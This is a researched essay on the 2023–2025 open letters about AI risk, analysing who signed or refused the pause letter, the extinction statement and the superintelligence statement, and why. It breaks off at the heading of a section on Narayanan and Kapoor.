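# Who signed and who refused the open letters on AI risk, 2023 to 2025

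## The three texts and what a signature on them means

Between 2023 and 2025, two nonprofits published three texts about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and collected signatures for each. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on the risks of powerful technologies since 2014, published an open letter asking companies to stop training their strongest systems for at least six months (the pause letter). Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy organisation, published a single sentence placing the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (the extinction statement). In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, by which it meant AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks (the superintelligence statement).

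The pause letter appeared during a commercial race. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in mid-March 2023. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the letter's early signers, recounts that between the two releases Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". The letter is dated 22 March, and Fortune (2023) was reporting on it by 29 March. The Future of Life Institute had gathered signatures before, for a 2015 letter urging research into making AI beneficial and for the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for the field.

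### The wording

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 | 22 October 2025 |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Length | About 600 words, plus footnotes | 22 words, plus a preamble | 30 words, plus a preamble |
| Diagnosis | Companies are racing to build systems that nobody can understand or control | AI carries a risk of human extinction | Companies aim to build superintelligence within a decade, with dangers from lost livelihoods to extinction |
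| Demand | A halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, with safety protocols and new regulation | Global priority for reducing the risk | A prohibition on developing superintelligence |
| Addressee | All AI labs, and governments if the labs do not act quickly | Nobody in particular | Nobody by name, though a prohibition implies governments |
| What would end it | No fixed end; a minimum of six months | Nothing to end | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |

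The Future of Life Institute's 600-word *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) describes an "out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds". It warns of machine propaganda, the automation of even fulfilling jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control over civilisation, and it objects to leaving such matters to "unelected tech leaders". OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important at some point; the letter says "That point is now". It calls for a public and verifiable halt, during which companies and outside experts would write protocols to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". It also calls for seven further measures, among them new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output and legal liability for harm.

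Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation in a training run to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", a phrase the letter had not defined. The institute also conceded that the accompanying governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both sign it, even if they disagree about whether the answer is regulation, research or a halt.

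With the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* the organiser went back to making a demand, but a short one. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported its launch on 22 October. The signers want a prohibition "not lifted before there is" both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Nobody has the job of certifying either condition. Even the target moves a little: the preamble concerns AI that beats all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas the institute's press officer, Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, wrote "most". (The launch release now bears a 2026 date.)

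Readers interpreted the demand in opposite ways. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, told the institute it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter.

### The groups that recur

Some of the people deciding whether to sign these texts were AI safety researchers, who work mainly on preventing severe accidents, misuse or loss of control from advanced AI. AI ethics researchers work mainly on harms AI already causes, such as bias, exploitation and the concentration of corporate power. The two fields overlap in subject matter. The pause letter's first footnote, for example, cites a well-known ethics paper on language models alongside books about superintelligence. But the fields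 also compete for attention. In May 2023, O'Brien of the Associated Press reported complaints that extinction warnings from AI's own makers hyped their products and distracted from rules on present problems.

Those makers, the leaders of frontier companies, form another group. Frontier companies train the most capable models, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, remarked that these leaders were in the unusual position of calling a technology gravely risky while hurrying to build it. Defenders of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, tend to fear that strict safety rules would leave a few large firms in control of AI.

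Some sceptics doubt the extinction scenario because they think the technology is too immature to threaten humanity, and others because they have never heard a convincing account of how it would. In *Existential Risk*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, welcomed "a sensible alternative to the narrative of AI as an extinction risk" and promised to listen to people who disagreed with him.

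Few political or religious figures signed the 2023 texts, but they were prominent among the signatories in 2025. They included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; evangelical leaders; and an AI adviser to the pope.

Each of these groups was divided over whether to sign, and some people belong to more than one group. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, a company known for an open-weight image generator, signed both 2023 texts.

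### What a signature records

At the launch of the superintelligence statement, Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said that "experts want to ban it". Whether a list of signatures can support that claim depends on why people sign.

In a reasonable model, a person signs when their agreement with the text, plus the value of being counted, outweighs the downsides. Agreement covers the whole text, so the parts the person dislikes count against it. The value of being counted is whatever the person hopes one more name will achieve, such as press coverage, pressure on regulators, or encouragement for a nervous colleague. The downsides might include an employer's displeasure, ridicule, or being listed beside somebody objectionable. Because agreement and value add together, a person who expects a letter to do a lot of good can sign it while only half believing it.

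Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signers of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said of signing, "You weigh it up". Moshe Vardi of Rice University signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small, and signers with reservations may have been more likely to reply, so the proportions are unreliable. But the interviews do show that some people signed despite agreeing very weakly with the letter. The Future of Life Institute, which published it, acknowledged this at the time, writing that "not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent".

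### Why a name may be missing

An absent name is harder still to interpret, because at least four causes leave the same blank.

Someone whose name is missing may never have been asked to sign. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter after consulting a few experts and heads of nonprofits, and they say the other signers learned of it only when they were invited to sign. Roose reported that the extinction statement went first to a handful of famous researchers and from there to people in the companies. All three organisers took signatures online, so in principle anyone could sign later, but the prominent names at the top of each list partly reflect who the organiser's contacts were.

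A person who didn't sign may also have agreed with the text but feared the consequences of signing. David Krueger, the machine-learning professor who initiated the extinction statement, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, extinction was a taboo topic and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, did not sign the pause letter but is the first signatory of the extinction statement. He left Google between the two, and *Heed the warning signs* in The Christian Science Monitor quotes his explanation: "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that."

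A later list gives some idea of how common this fear can be. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies signed a statement that let them stay anonymous. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy saved that month, lists 1,134 signers, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some of them would presumably not have signed if the statement had required names.

Other people worry about AI risk but disagree with the proposed remedy. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google turned down the voluntary pause in March 2023, but several of them signed the extinction statement in May. Mowshowitz also declined to sign the pause letter, which he thought was deeply flawed, but he signed both later texts.

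Finally, a person may reject the diagnosis, as sceptics of catastrophe do. Of the four causes, only this one implies disagreement about the danger, though a casual reader is likely to read every missing name that way. Someone whom nobody asked may hold any opinion, someone who agreed but was afraid to sign makes the list an undercount, and someone who rejects the remedy may be as alarmed as any signer. More than one cause can apply to the same person, and the list does not show which.

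### Content, breadth and common knowledge

Organisers know that every additional claim gives somebody a reason not to sign. If 90 per cent of a profession accepted each claim in a text, independently of the rest, only about 35 per cent (0.9 to the tenth power) would accept all the claims in a text with ten. The real loss is smaller because opinions tend to cluster and people like Vardi sign despite their objections, but adding claims still reduces support. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that he had avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it "dilutes the message". He wanted people who disagreed about the specific dangers and remedies to be able to sign together.

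With that breadth, each signature commits the signer to less. A company head could sign the extinction statement and still approve a larger training run without contradicting it, but approving that run would contradict the pause letter.

The superintelligence statement does not fit this pattern well. It contains a stronger demand than the extinction statement, yet the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes its signers as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. I think this is because a statement's content affects who signs as well as how many.

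A prohibition on superintelligence would require a great sacrifice from the head of a company that plans to build it and none from a pastor or a broadcaster.

Besides persuading governments, such texts are meant to show how many people share a concern. In the preambles to the extinction and superintelligence statements, both organisers wrote that they wanted to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who share the concern. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* traces the idea's role in coordination back to David Hume. Without common knowledge, ten researchers may each worry about extinction but keep quiet because they expect the other nine to laugh, and their silence reinforces that expectation. Hendrycks thought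 the field was in roughly this state in 2023, with a "very common misconception" that only a handful of people were worried.

A public list can break the silence because its readers see the names and know that their colleagues see them too. The political scientist Michael Chwe, quoted in Postrel's *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*, makes the same point about ceremonies, which he says work by "letting audience members know what other audience members know". *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* provides experimental support. Participants chose between a certain profit from working alone and a larger one that they would receive only if a partner also chose to cooperate. More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both than when a messenger told both, or when each learned them separately. A career is a bigger stake than a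 payoff in an experiment, but speaking up is similarly safer when others do it too.

This also helps to explain why organisers collect the first names in private. An embargo lets the earliest signers appear together instead of one at a time, though the Future of Life Institute's embargo leaked. Publicity also draws attention to people who have not signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists executives who had signed, then adds that "leaders from Meta have not signed".

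### One researcher, three decisions

Ines Calder, a hypothetical university researcher in speech recognition, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at one in twenty. She wants governments to regulate AI, and a frontier AI company funds two of her doctoral students. In March 2023 a colleague forwards her the pause letter. She agrees with the letter about the race between AI labs, but she doesn't sign it because she doubts that a six-month pause would achieve anything and doesn't want to explain the phrase about unelected tech leaders to her sponsor.

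In May she reads the extinction statement and finds nothing in it to dispute. Her sponsor's chief executive has already signed, so signing no longer carries the risk that worried her in March, and she adds her name. By October 2025 she works for that company. She would welcome a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but she does not sign the statement calling for one because her employer intends to build superintelligence.

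She signed only the second of the three texts. Her estimate of the risk was one in twenty throughout, though someone comparing the lists might conclude that she became alarmed in the spring of 2023 and had calmed down by the autumn of 2025.

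## The March 2023 pause letter: who signed and why

While drafting the pause letter, staff at the Future of Life Institute took advice from Stuart Russell and from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. The staff then spent several weeks privately approaching researchers and people in the industry. According to Struckman and Kupiec, hundreds of them had signed by the time the letter appeared.

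The institute released the letter on Wednesday 29 March, a week after the date on it. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer* (2023), a notice from Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, also dates his signature to the 29th. That is presumably the day his signature became public, not the day he agreed to sign.

The letter's wording changed very late. A draft quoted in Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* would have stopped work on systems stronger than GPT-4 "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the magazine that the company was not training GPT-5, and the final letter omits the phrase. Including it would have made the letter a request to halt one particular project at one company. If Wong was right, the halt requested in the final letter would have kept OpenAI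 from starting its next big model but would not have interrupted one already under way.

Signature counts differ. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that more than 50,000 people signed in under two months, but the Future of Life Institute reported "more than 30,000" in September 2023, and its page for the letter showed 31,810 in August 2026. The institute tightened its checks after pranksters added false names at the launch, so the higher figure may include names it later removed, and the institute's lower count is safer to use.

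### What the letter asked for

The letter called for companies and independent experts to use the six months to write the safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers build a system of regulation. The letter's proposals included new regulators, watermarking, liability for harm, auditing and certification, public money for technical safety research, and institutions that could cope with the economic and political disruption AI would cause, "especially to democracy".

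The protocols had to meet a very demanding standard, safety "beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote claims ample legal precedent for this standard and cites principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That test is much weaker, because a company could show that its model posed no unreasonable risk and still leave plenty of room for reasonable doubt about its safety.

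The request to track large pools of computing power is easier to defend. Training the strongest models takes many specialised chips, so a regulator who knows where the chips are knows roughly who can train such a model. Max Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that only a few companies make the chips, and that the data centres that house them use megawatts of power and are visible from space. He wanted chip makers to be required to check who their big customers were, as banks do.

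Chip tracking would also have helped verify the pause. The letter says that the pause should be "public and verifiable" but, as Kahn noted in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023), it does not say how to verify it. Chip tracking is the obvious method, but the letter lists it among the things governments were supposed to build during the pause, so for at least the first few months the companies would have had to trust each other to comply.

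The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies could not agree to a pause quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) says staff believed the companies would like a pause but feared losing ground to rivals. Tegmark later told Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review, in an interview reproduced in AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the "pause" letter*, that a company that paused alone would fall behind and its chief executive would lose the job to somebody who didn't want to pause. A government can remove that fear by stopping everyone at once. But the letter names no government, law or agency, and Wired's reporters thought a moratorium unlikely within six months.

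The drafters tried to keep the demand narrow. Companies could keep their products on the market and go on making existing systems more accurate and reliable. Only a handful of firms could train anything stronger than GPT-4, so only they would have to stop. The institute responded to the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that.

The letter also lists human cloning and eugenics among technologies on which society has "hit pause". The FAQs add a precedent from 1975, the Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted their own experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Those biologists were stopping their own work, whereas most people who signed the pause letter had no giant training run to stop, which weakens the comparison with Asilomar.

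### Signers by kind

| Kind | Notable signers |
|---|---|
| AI researchers | Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell; John Hopfield, who invented a type of neural network; Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning; Peter Stone of the University of Texas |
| Technology founders | Elon Musk (Tesla, SpaceX); Steve Wozniak (Apple); Emad Mostaque (Stability AI); Jaan Tallinn (Skype); Evan Sharp (Pinterest) |
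| Critics of current AI | Gary Marcus, a psychologist and entrepreneur |
| Social scientists and historians | Daron Acemoglu, an economist; Danielle Allen, a political scientist; Yuval Noah Harari, a historian |
| Humane-technology and policy campaigners | Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin (Center for Humane Technology); Marc Rotenberg (Center for AI and Digital Policy) |
| AI safety and existential-risk organisations | Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre (Future of Life Institute); Connor Leahy (Conjecture); Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge) |

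The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who knew many of the signers, remarked in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that many of them "probably agree with each other about little else". They did give different reasons for signing, and a signer's profession is a poor guide to the reason.

Bengio stands out because he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on which ChatGPT rests. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he said that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but that machines could now pass for people in conversation and ChatGPT had given the less cautious companies a commercial advantage. He worried about disinformation and about power collecting in the hands of a few people, companies or countries. He denied that GPT-4 would become autonomous and said that the likely danger was people using such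 tools maliciously or carelessly. On existential risk, he distanced himself from much of the writing on "long-termism", a school of thought that gives great weight to the far future.

Later in 2023 he put more weight on the risk of losing control of AI. On The New Yorker Radio Hour he said that short-term disruption of democracies was a real possibility and that loss of control could follow in the coming years, with worse effects. He and most of his colleagues had expected systems as competent as GPT-4 in ten or twenty years and human-level AI in perhaps fifty, so their "horizon for risk just got much shorter". Both statements explain why he signed, but the letter alone doesn't show which concern he had in mind in March, and his views were evidently changing.

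Russell had long worried about control, but Stone told Wired that he disagreed with parts of the letter and was not personally concerned about existential dangers. He said people had barely begun to learn how ChatGPT could be used and misused when GPT-4 replaced it. That is a good argument for a pause whether or not superintelligence is possible.

Marcus's complaint was that AI systems are unreliable, a point he has made for years and almost the opposite of fearing that they were becoming too clever. Snider, in *Citing Risks to Humanity, AI and Tech Leaders Demand Pause on AI*, quotes him describing "a perfect storm of corporate irresponsibility, widespread adoption, lack of regulation" and unknowns. Rotenberg was a privacy and policy advocate whose organisation was also about to ask the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI and ban upgrades to ChatGPT until safeguards were in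 place.

Among the founders, Mostaque was asking for a pause in his own industry, and said it was time "to put commercial priorities to the side". Wozniak wanted rules that would hold humans responsible for what AI does and stop "horrible people" from using it. Tallinn, who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said he had supported the letter to make the growing fears of AI experts known and to see how people would respond.

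Musk's signature got the most attention and is the hardest to interpret. He co-founded OpenAI and was its biggest early donor, broke with it in 2018, and later objected to its turn towards profit. Nevada business records show that he incorporated a new AI company, X.AI, on 9 March, nearly three weeks before the letter came out. Tegmark told Heikkilä that Musk wanted a pause but, as long as there wasn't one, felt "he has to also stay in the game". This is at least coherent, since a person can want everyone to stop and still prefer racing to stopping alone, and the letter itself assumed that company heads thought this way. But a competitor who was behind and wanted time to catch up could be expected to say the same thing, and the signature is consistent with both explanations.

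Some employees of the companies the letter criticised also signed. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* reported that engineers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had signed. Another signer, an engineer at a large technology company who spoke to Wired anonymously, doubted that six months would be enough but thought "we need that time to think about what policies we need". Ken Holstein, a human-computer interaction researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, signed but asked the institute to remove his name after a day.

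### The Struckman and Kupiec study

Public statements like these come mostly from people whom journalists already wanted to quote. To hear from other signers, MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec emailed the first hundred whose addresses they could find, for a course project in spring 2023. They also emailed nearly every early signer at MIT, since a message from an MIT address was likely to reach them. About a quarter replied, in interviews or through questionnaires. The respondents came from five continents and included retired academics, working researchers, law professors and company heads. All the interviewees approved the way the paper presented them.

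Few of them had expected a pause, but some still liked the idea. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be "particularly wise" to step back and let everybody breathe. Others, like Moshe Vardi, disagreed with almost all of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

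So why sign? Struckman and Kupiec found that people wanted to reach one or more of three audiences.

The letter was meant to give the companies' own developers an excuse to slow down. Many signers were technologists who sympathised with these developers and saw them as caught in a competition that nobody could leave safely. Reiner hoped that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, thought this was naive. He argued that people who believed they had a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build human-level AI would not let a group of researchers stop them.

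Signers who shared Perilli's doubts tended to look to regulators. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol. "Regulators will." Their expectations varied. Phillip Isola of MIT was encouraged by how fast the Biden administration was moving, though he expected it to "mess it up". John Edwards of Aston University thought governments generally don't understand technology except as a source of tax.

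Signers were most confident about the third audience, the public, and some saw the pause as a means of getting its attention. Baeza-Yates disliked both the letter's request and its reasons, but signed because the famous names already on it gave it "a potential for public impact". Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in new situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and the proposed rules, even if the moratorium failed. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

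Their worries varied even more. Many began with the fact that developers don't understand how their own models work. Winfield called releasing such models "just bad engineering", and asked what would happen if railway companies moved fast and broke things. Barto compared releasing them to building a new kind of bridge and letting the public try it out.

Several signers also feared that AI would flood politics with persuasive falsehoods, and Edwards thought that people might end up believing only what they heard face to face. Vardi expected fraudulent emails to become more numerous and more convincing. Benjamin Rosman worried about criminals cloning a relative's voice to fake a kidnapping. Camilo Rojas of MIT disliked chatbots marketed as "coaches", because people form strong bonds with a coach. Most interviewees mentioned job losses. Winfield was angry that the workers who screen violent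 and disturbing material for technology companies, often in poorer countries, are poorly paid and lack psychological support. Reiner thought that a very few companies were close to having more power than the largest nation states, and that the world was "walking blindly" into it. Very few people mentioned the energy and water that AI consumes.

AI ethics researchers had been voicing most of these worries for years. A few signers, such as the software researcher James Koppel, worried mainly about extinction, but it would be wrong to assume that all the early signers did.

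The signers did not agree about the remedy either. They all wanted the field to slow down, and none thought that society could leave AI entirely to the market. But Koppel considered any system more powerful than GPT-4 unsafe to build, and said that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try. Vardi, Isola and one anonymous respondent mentioned controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons. Barto wanted strict rules for industry that would leave research alone. Perilli did not want OpenAI "to stop doing what it's doing", although the letter he signed called for roughly that.

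This evidence is limited. Struckman and Kupiec received few replies, deliberately over-represented their own university, and drew on early signers, many of whom the institute had approached personally. Their paper had not been peer-reviewed. The tens of thousands who signed later, after seeing the letter in the news, may well have believed more of it.

The timing of the replies is also a problem, because nearly all of them date from between 20 April and 8 May, when it was already obvious that the companies were not pausing. A signer who had hoped for a halt in March had some reason to remember being more realistic. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Bengio described the hope as slim in the blog post he wrote shortly after signing.

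Struckman and Kupiec later published a shorter version that was more cautious about proportions. The original paper says "almost none" of the signers expected much of a pause, while the later one says "many" neither anticipated nor advocated one. The original also says "a large majority" did not envisage the apocalyptic scenario, while the later one says many were not mainly concerned with existential risk. The shorter version omits the named quotations, including Vardi's. The main findings remain, but the later wording better reflects what 37 replies can support.

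### What followed

No company announced a six-month halt in response to the letter, and no government imposed one. On 22 September 2023, six months after the letter's official date, Tegmark told Albergotti that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He said his key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because they had kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites.

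This explanation is a little convenient, because two days after the launch Tegmark's institute said its "central hope" was that the companies would pause in order to coordinate. The institute could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, and the signers' low expectations in April suggest that Tegmark was not simply inventing an excuse. Still, judging the campaign by how much conversation it started is a much easier test than judging it by whether it achieved the halt it asked for.

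By that test the letter did quite well. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the organisers said that it had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". They noted that the European Union had since strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings, the White House had called emergency meetings, and polls had shown widespread public concern. Several signers were pleased. Russell joked that humanity had answered a warning from aliens with an out-of-office message and had now finally read the email. Allen said she was relieved that governments were picking up the work.

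Marcus wrote in the same press release that there had been "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". He added that no new laws had passed, no major company had committed to revealing what data it trained on, and nobody had found a way to stop language models from making things up. Tegmark partly agreed. He told Heikkilä that the attempt to widen the range of acceptable opinion had succeeded, but that the companies were "still going full steam ahead" and America had no meaningful regulation.

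Journalists reached a similar conclusion. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to win a moratorium but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. It also reported that Aguirre, the institute's executive director, was now talking about "slowing down" AI through a British summit planned for November. Reid Hoffman, an investor in the field, thought the letter had damaged its organisers' credibility with developers, whose help they would need.

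It is difficult to say how much of the political activity the letter caused. The European Union had been working on its AI law since before the boom in chatbots, and Rotenberg's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission was already in preparation when the letter came out. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming people independently of the letter, and by September the extinction statement had also made headlines. The letter probably made some of this attention come sooner, and it gave worried people something to point to, which is what many of the early signers had wanted. There is much less evidence that it changed what any company built. Reiner thought the companies had slowed down a little, but conceded that it was "impossible to know".

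A year later, the organisers themselves thought the companies had not paused. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote that "if anything they have sped up", with vast investments in infrastructure to train still larger systems. He counted three government actions as progress: President Biden's executive order, which directed developers to share safety test results with the government; the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries promised to cooperate on AI safety; and the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter that month, *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024), called this "an unbelievable amount of progress and momentum". President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

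A year after the letter, most of what it had requested was still missing. Aguirre continued to ask for shared safety protocols with outside audits, regulators with real powers, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Companies faced little or no legal liability when people misused their systems, for example to make pornographic deepfakes. In March 2023 the institute had asked companies to act first, and governments to step in only if the companies failed to. In 2024 Aguirre addressed lawmakers, writing that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside".

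## Who refused the pause letter, and their different reasons

On 30 March 2023, a day after the pause letter came out, Meyer (2023) noted in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had barely responded. Plenty of other people had, and many of them disliked the letter, though for different reasons. Several critics said it greatly exaggerated how powerful AI was, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, said it greatly understated the seriousness of the situation.

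The table sorts the main refusals by what each person objected to. A refusal here means any public rejection of the letter, whether or not the Future of Life Institute had invited the person to sign.

| Who | Diagnosis | Remedy | Wording | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell (AI ethics) | Wrong: the harm comes from companies, not from powerful machines | Wanted disclosure and accountability instead | Hype that treats software as a mind | Objected to its longtermism |
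| Narayanan and Kapoor (computer science) | Right topics, wrong harms | Containment does not suit AI | Believes the companies' own claims | Little objection |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Partly agreed | Unclear where to pause | Main complaint: too little technical detail | Little objection |
| Hoffman (LinkedIn, Inflection AI) | Problems can be fixed along the way | A blanket pause is foolish | Little objection | Accused its supporters of virtue signalling |
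| LeCun (Meta) and Ng (Landing AI) | Human-level AI is decades away | Regulate products, not research | Hype | Little objection |
| Yudkowsky (AI safety) | Far too mild | Far too weak | "Human-competitive" is the wrong threshold | Respected the signers |

### The researchers whose work the letter cited

In the letter's first footnote, the Future of Life Institute cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" to support the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. In that 2021 paper, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised the rush to build ever larger language models. The paper contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, according to Kahn. Gebru replied to the letter on Twitter, in a post reported by NDTV, "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper."

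Max Tegmark defended the citation in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. He said citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. That rule is sensible, but Gebru objected to the sentence itself, because the paper warns against inflated claims about what AI can do.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had a different complaint about the use of her work. She had argued that AI already in use could affect how people make decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to contribute to a catastrophe. She also thought it "pretty rich" for Elon Musk to sign a letter that warned of propaganda, given reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter since he bought it.

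The letter cited twelve pieces of research. Reuters reported objections from four researchers, but three had worked on the same paper, so the objections concerned two of the twelve. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom the letter also cited, stood by it. The headlines about experts disowning the letter were accurate but did not show what most of the cited researchers thought.

The four Stochastic Parrots authors replied jointly on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They argued that phrases like "powerful digital minds" lead people to imagine a sentient being behind the text, trust a chatbot more than they should, and blame the machine instead of the company that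 made it when it does damage. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote, in a passage quoted by Axbom (2023). If they are right, a warning about runaway AI helps the companies even when its writers mean to criticise them.

The authors also criticised the letter's organiser, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), as a longtermist organisation broadly aligned with a vision of enhanced posthumans who colonise space and create trillions of digital people. They were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed its letter. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's account of AI "benefits the supporters of FLI". Musk's foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Tegmark said that Musk had no part in drafting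 the letter and that it was "not about one company".

Even so, the authors liked some of the letter's proposals. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with the request for watermarks and other ways to tell real media from synthetic, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. They wanted the law to go further and require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for their products' output. In a passage reproduced in Coldewey's *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* (2023), they wrote that the AI race is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". A six-month pause would still have let the companies decide which direction AI development took.

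Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, supported them three days later. Its *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) said that the last thing anyone needed was more self-regulation by the industry, and asked for laws that protect people's rights now. The pause letter did ask for regulation, but it asked the companies to stop voluntarily first and to help write their own safety protocols.

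The Future of Life Institute answered both charges in its FAQs, published the same day as the joint statement. It replied "Absolutely not" to people who asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power and environmental damage among the harms that deserve work, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for US action against misleading claims about AI. It wrote that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges". On the charge of hype, the institute said it was assuming that human-level AI was possible and would come sooner than many people had expected, and admitted that it might be wrong.

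The institute's policy work is a good answer to the charge that it ignored present harms. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the letter diverted attention from them, because an organisation can care about two problems and still write a letter that leads journalists to cover only one. The letter's effect on attention is hard to judge. It prompted much news coverage of digital minds, but the row over it also got the ethicists' statement into TechCrunch, Fox Business and PC Gamer.

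Many signers also shared the ethicists' worries. Alan Winfield, for example, was angry about the treatment of workers who screen violent material, and the joint statement similarly condemned the exploitation of workers. Winfield and Gebru disagreed mainly about whether this letter would help, and much less about what AI companies were doing wrong.

Bender had not changed her mind by May 2026, when she told the BBC that AI companies' warnings about their own products were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

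### Narayanan and Kapoor on the letter's harms

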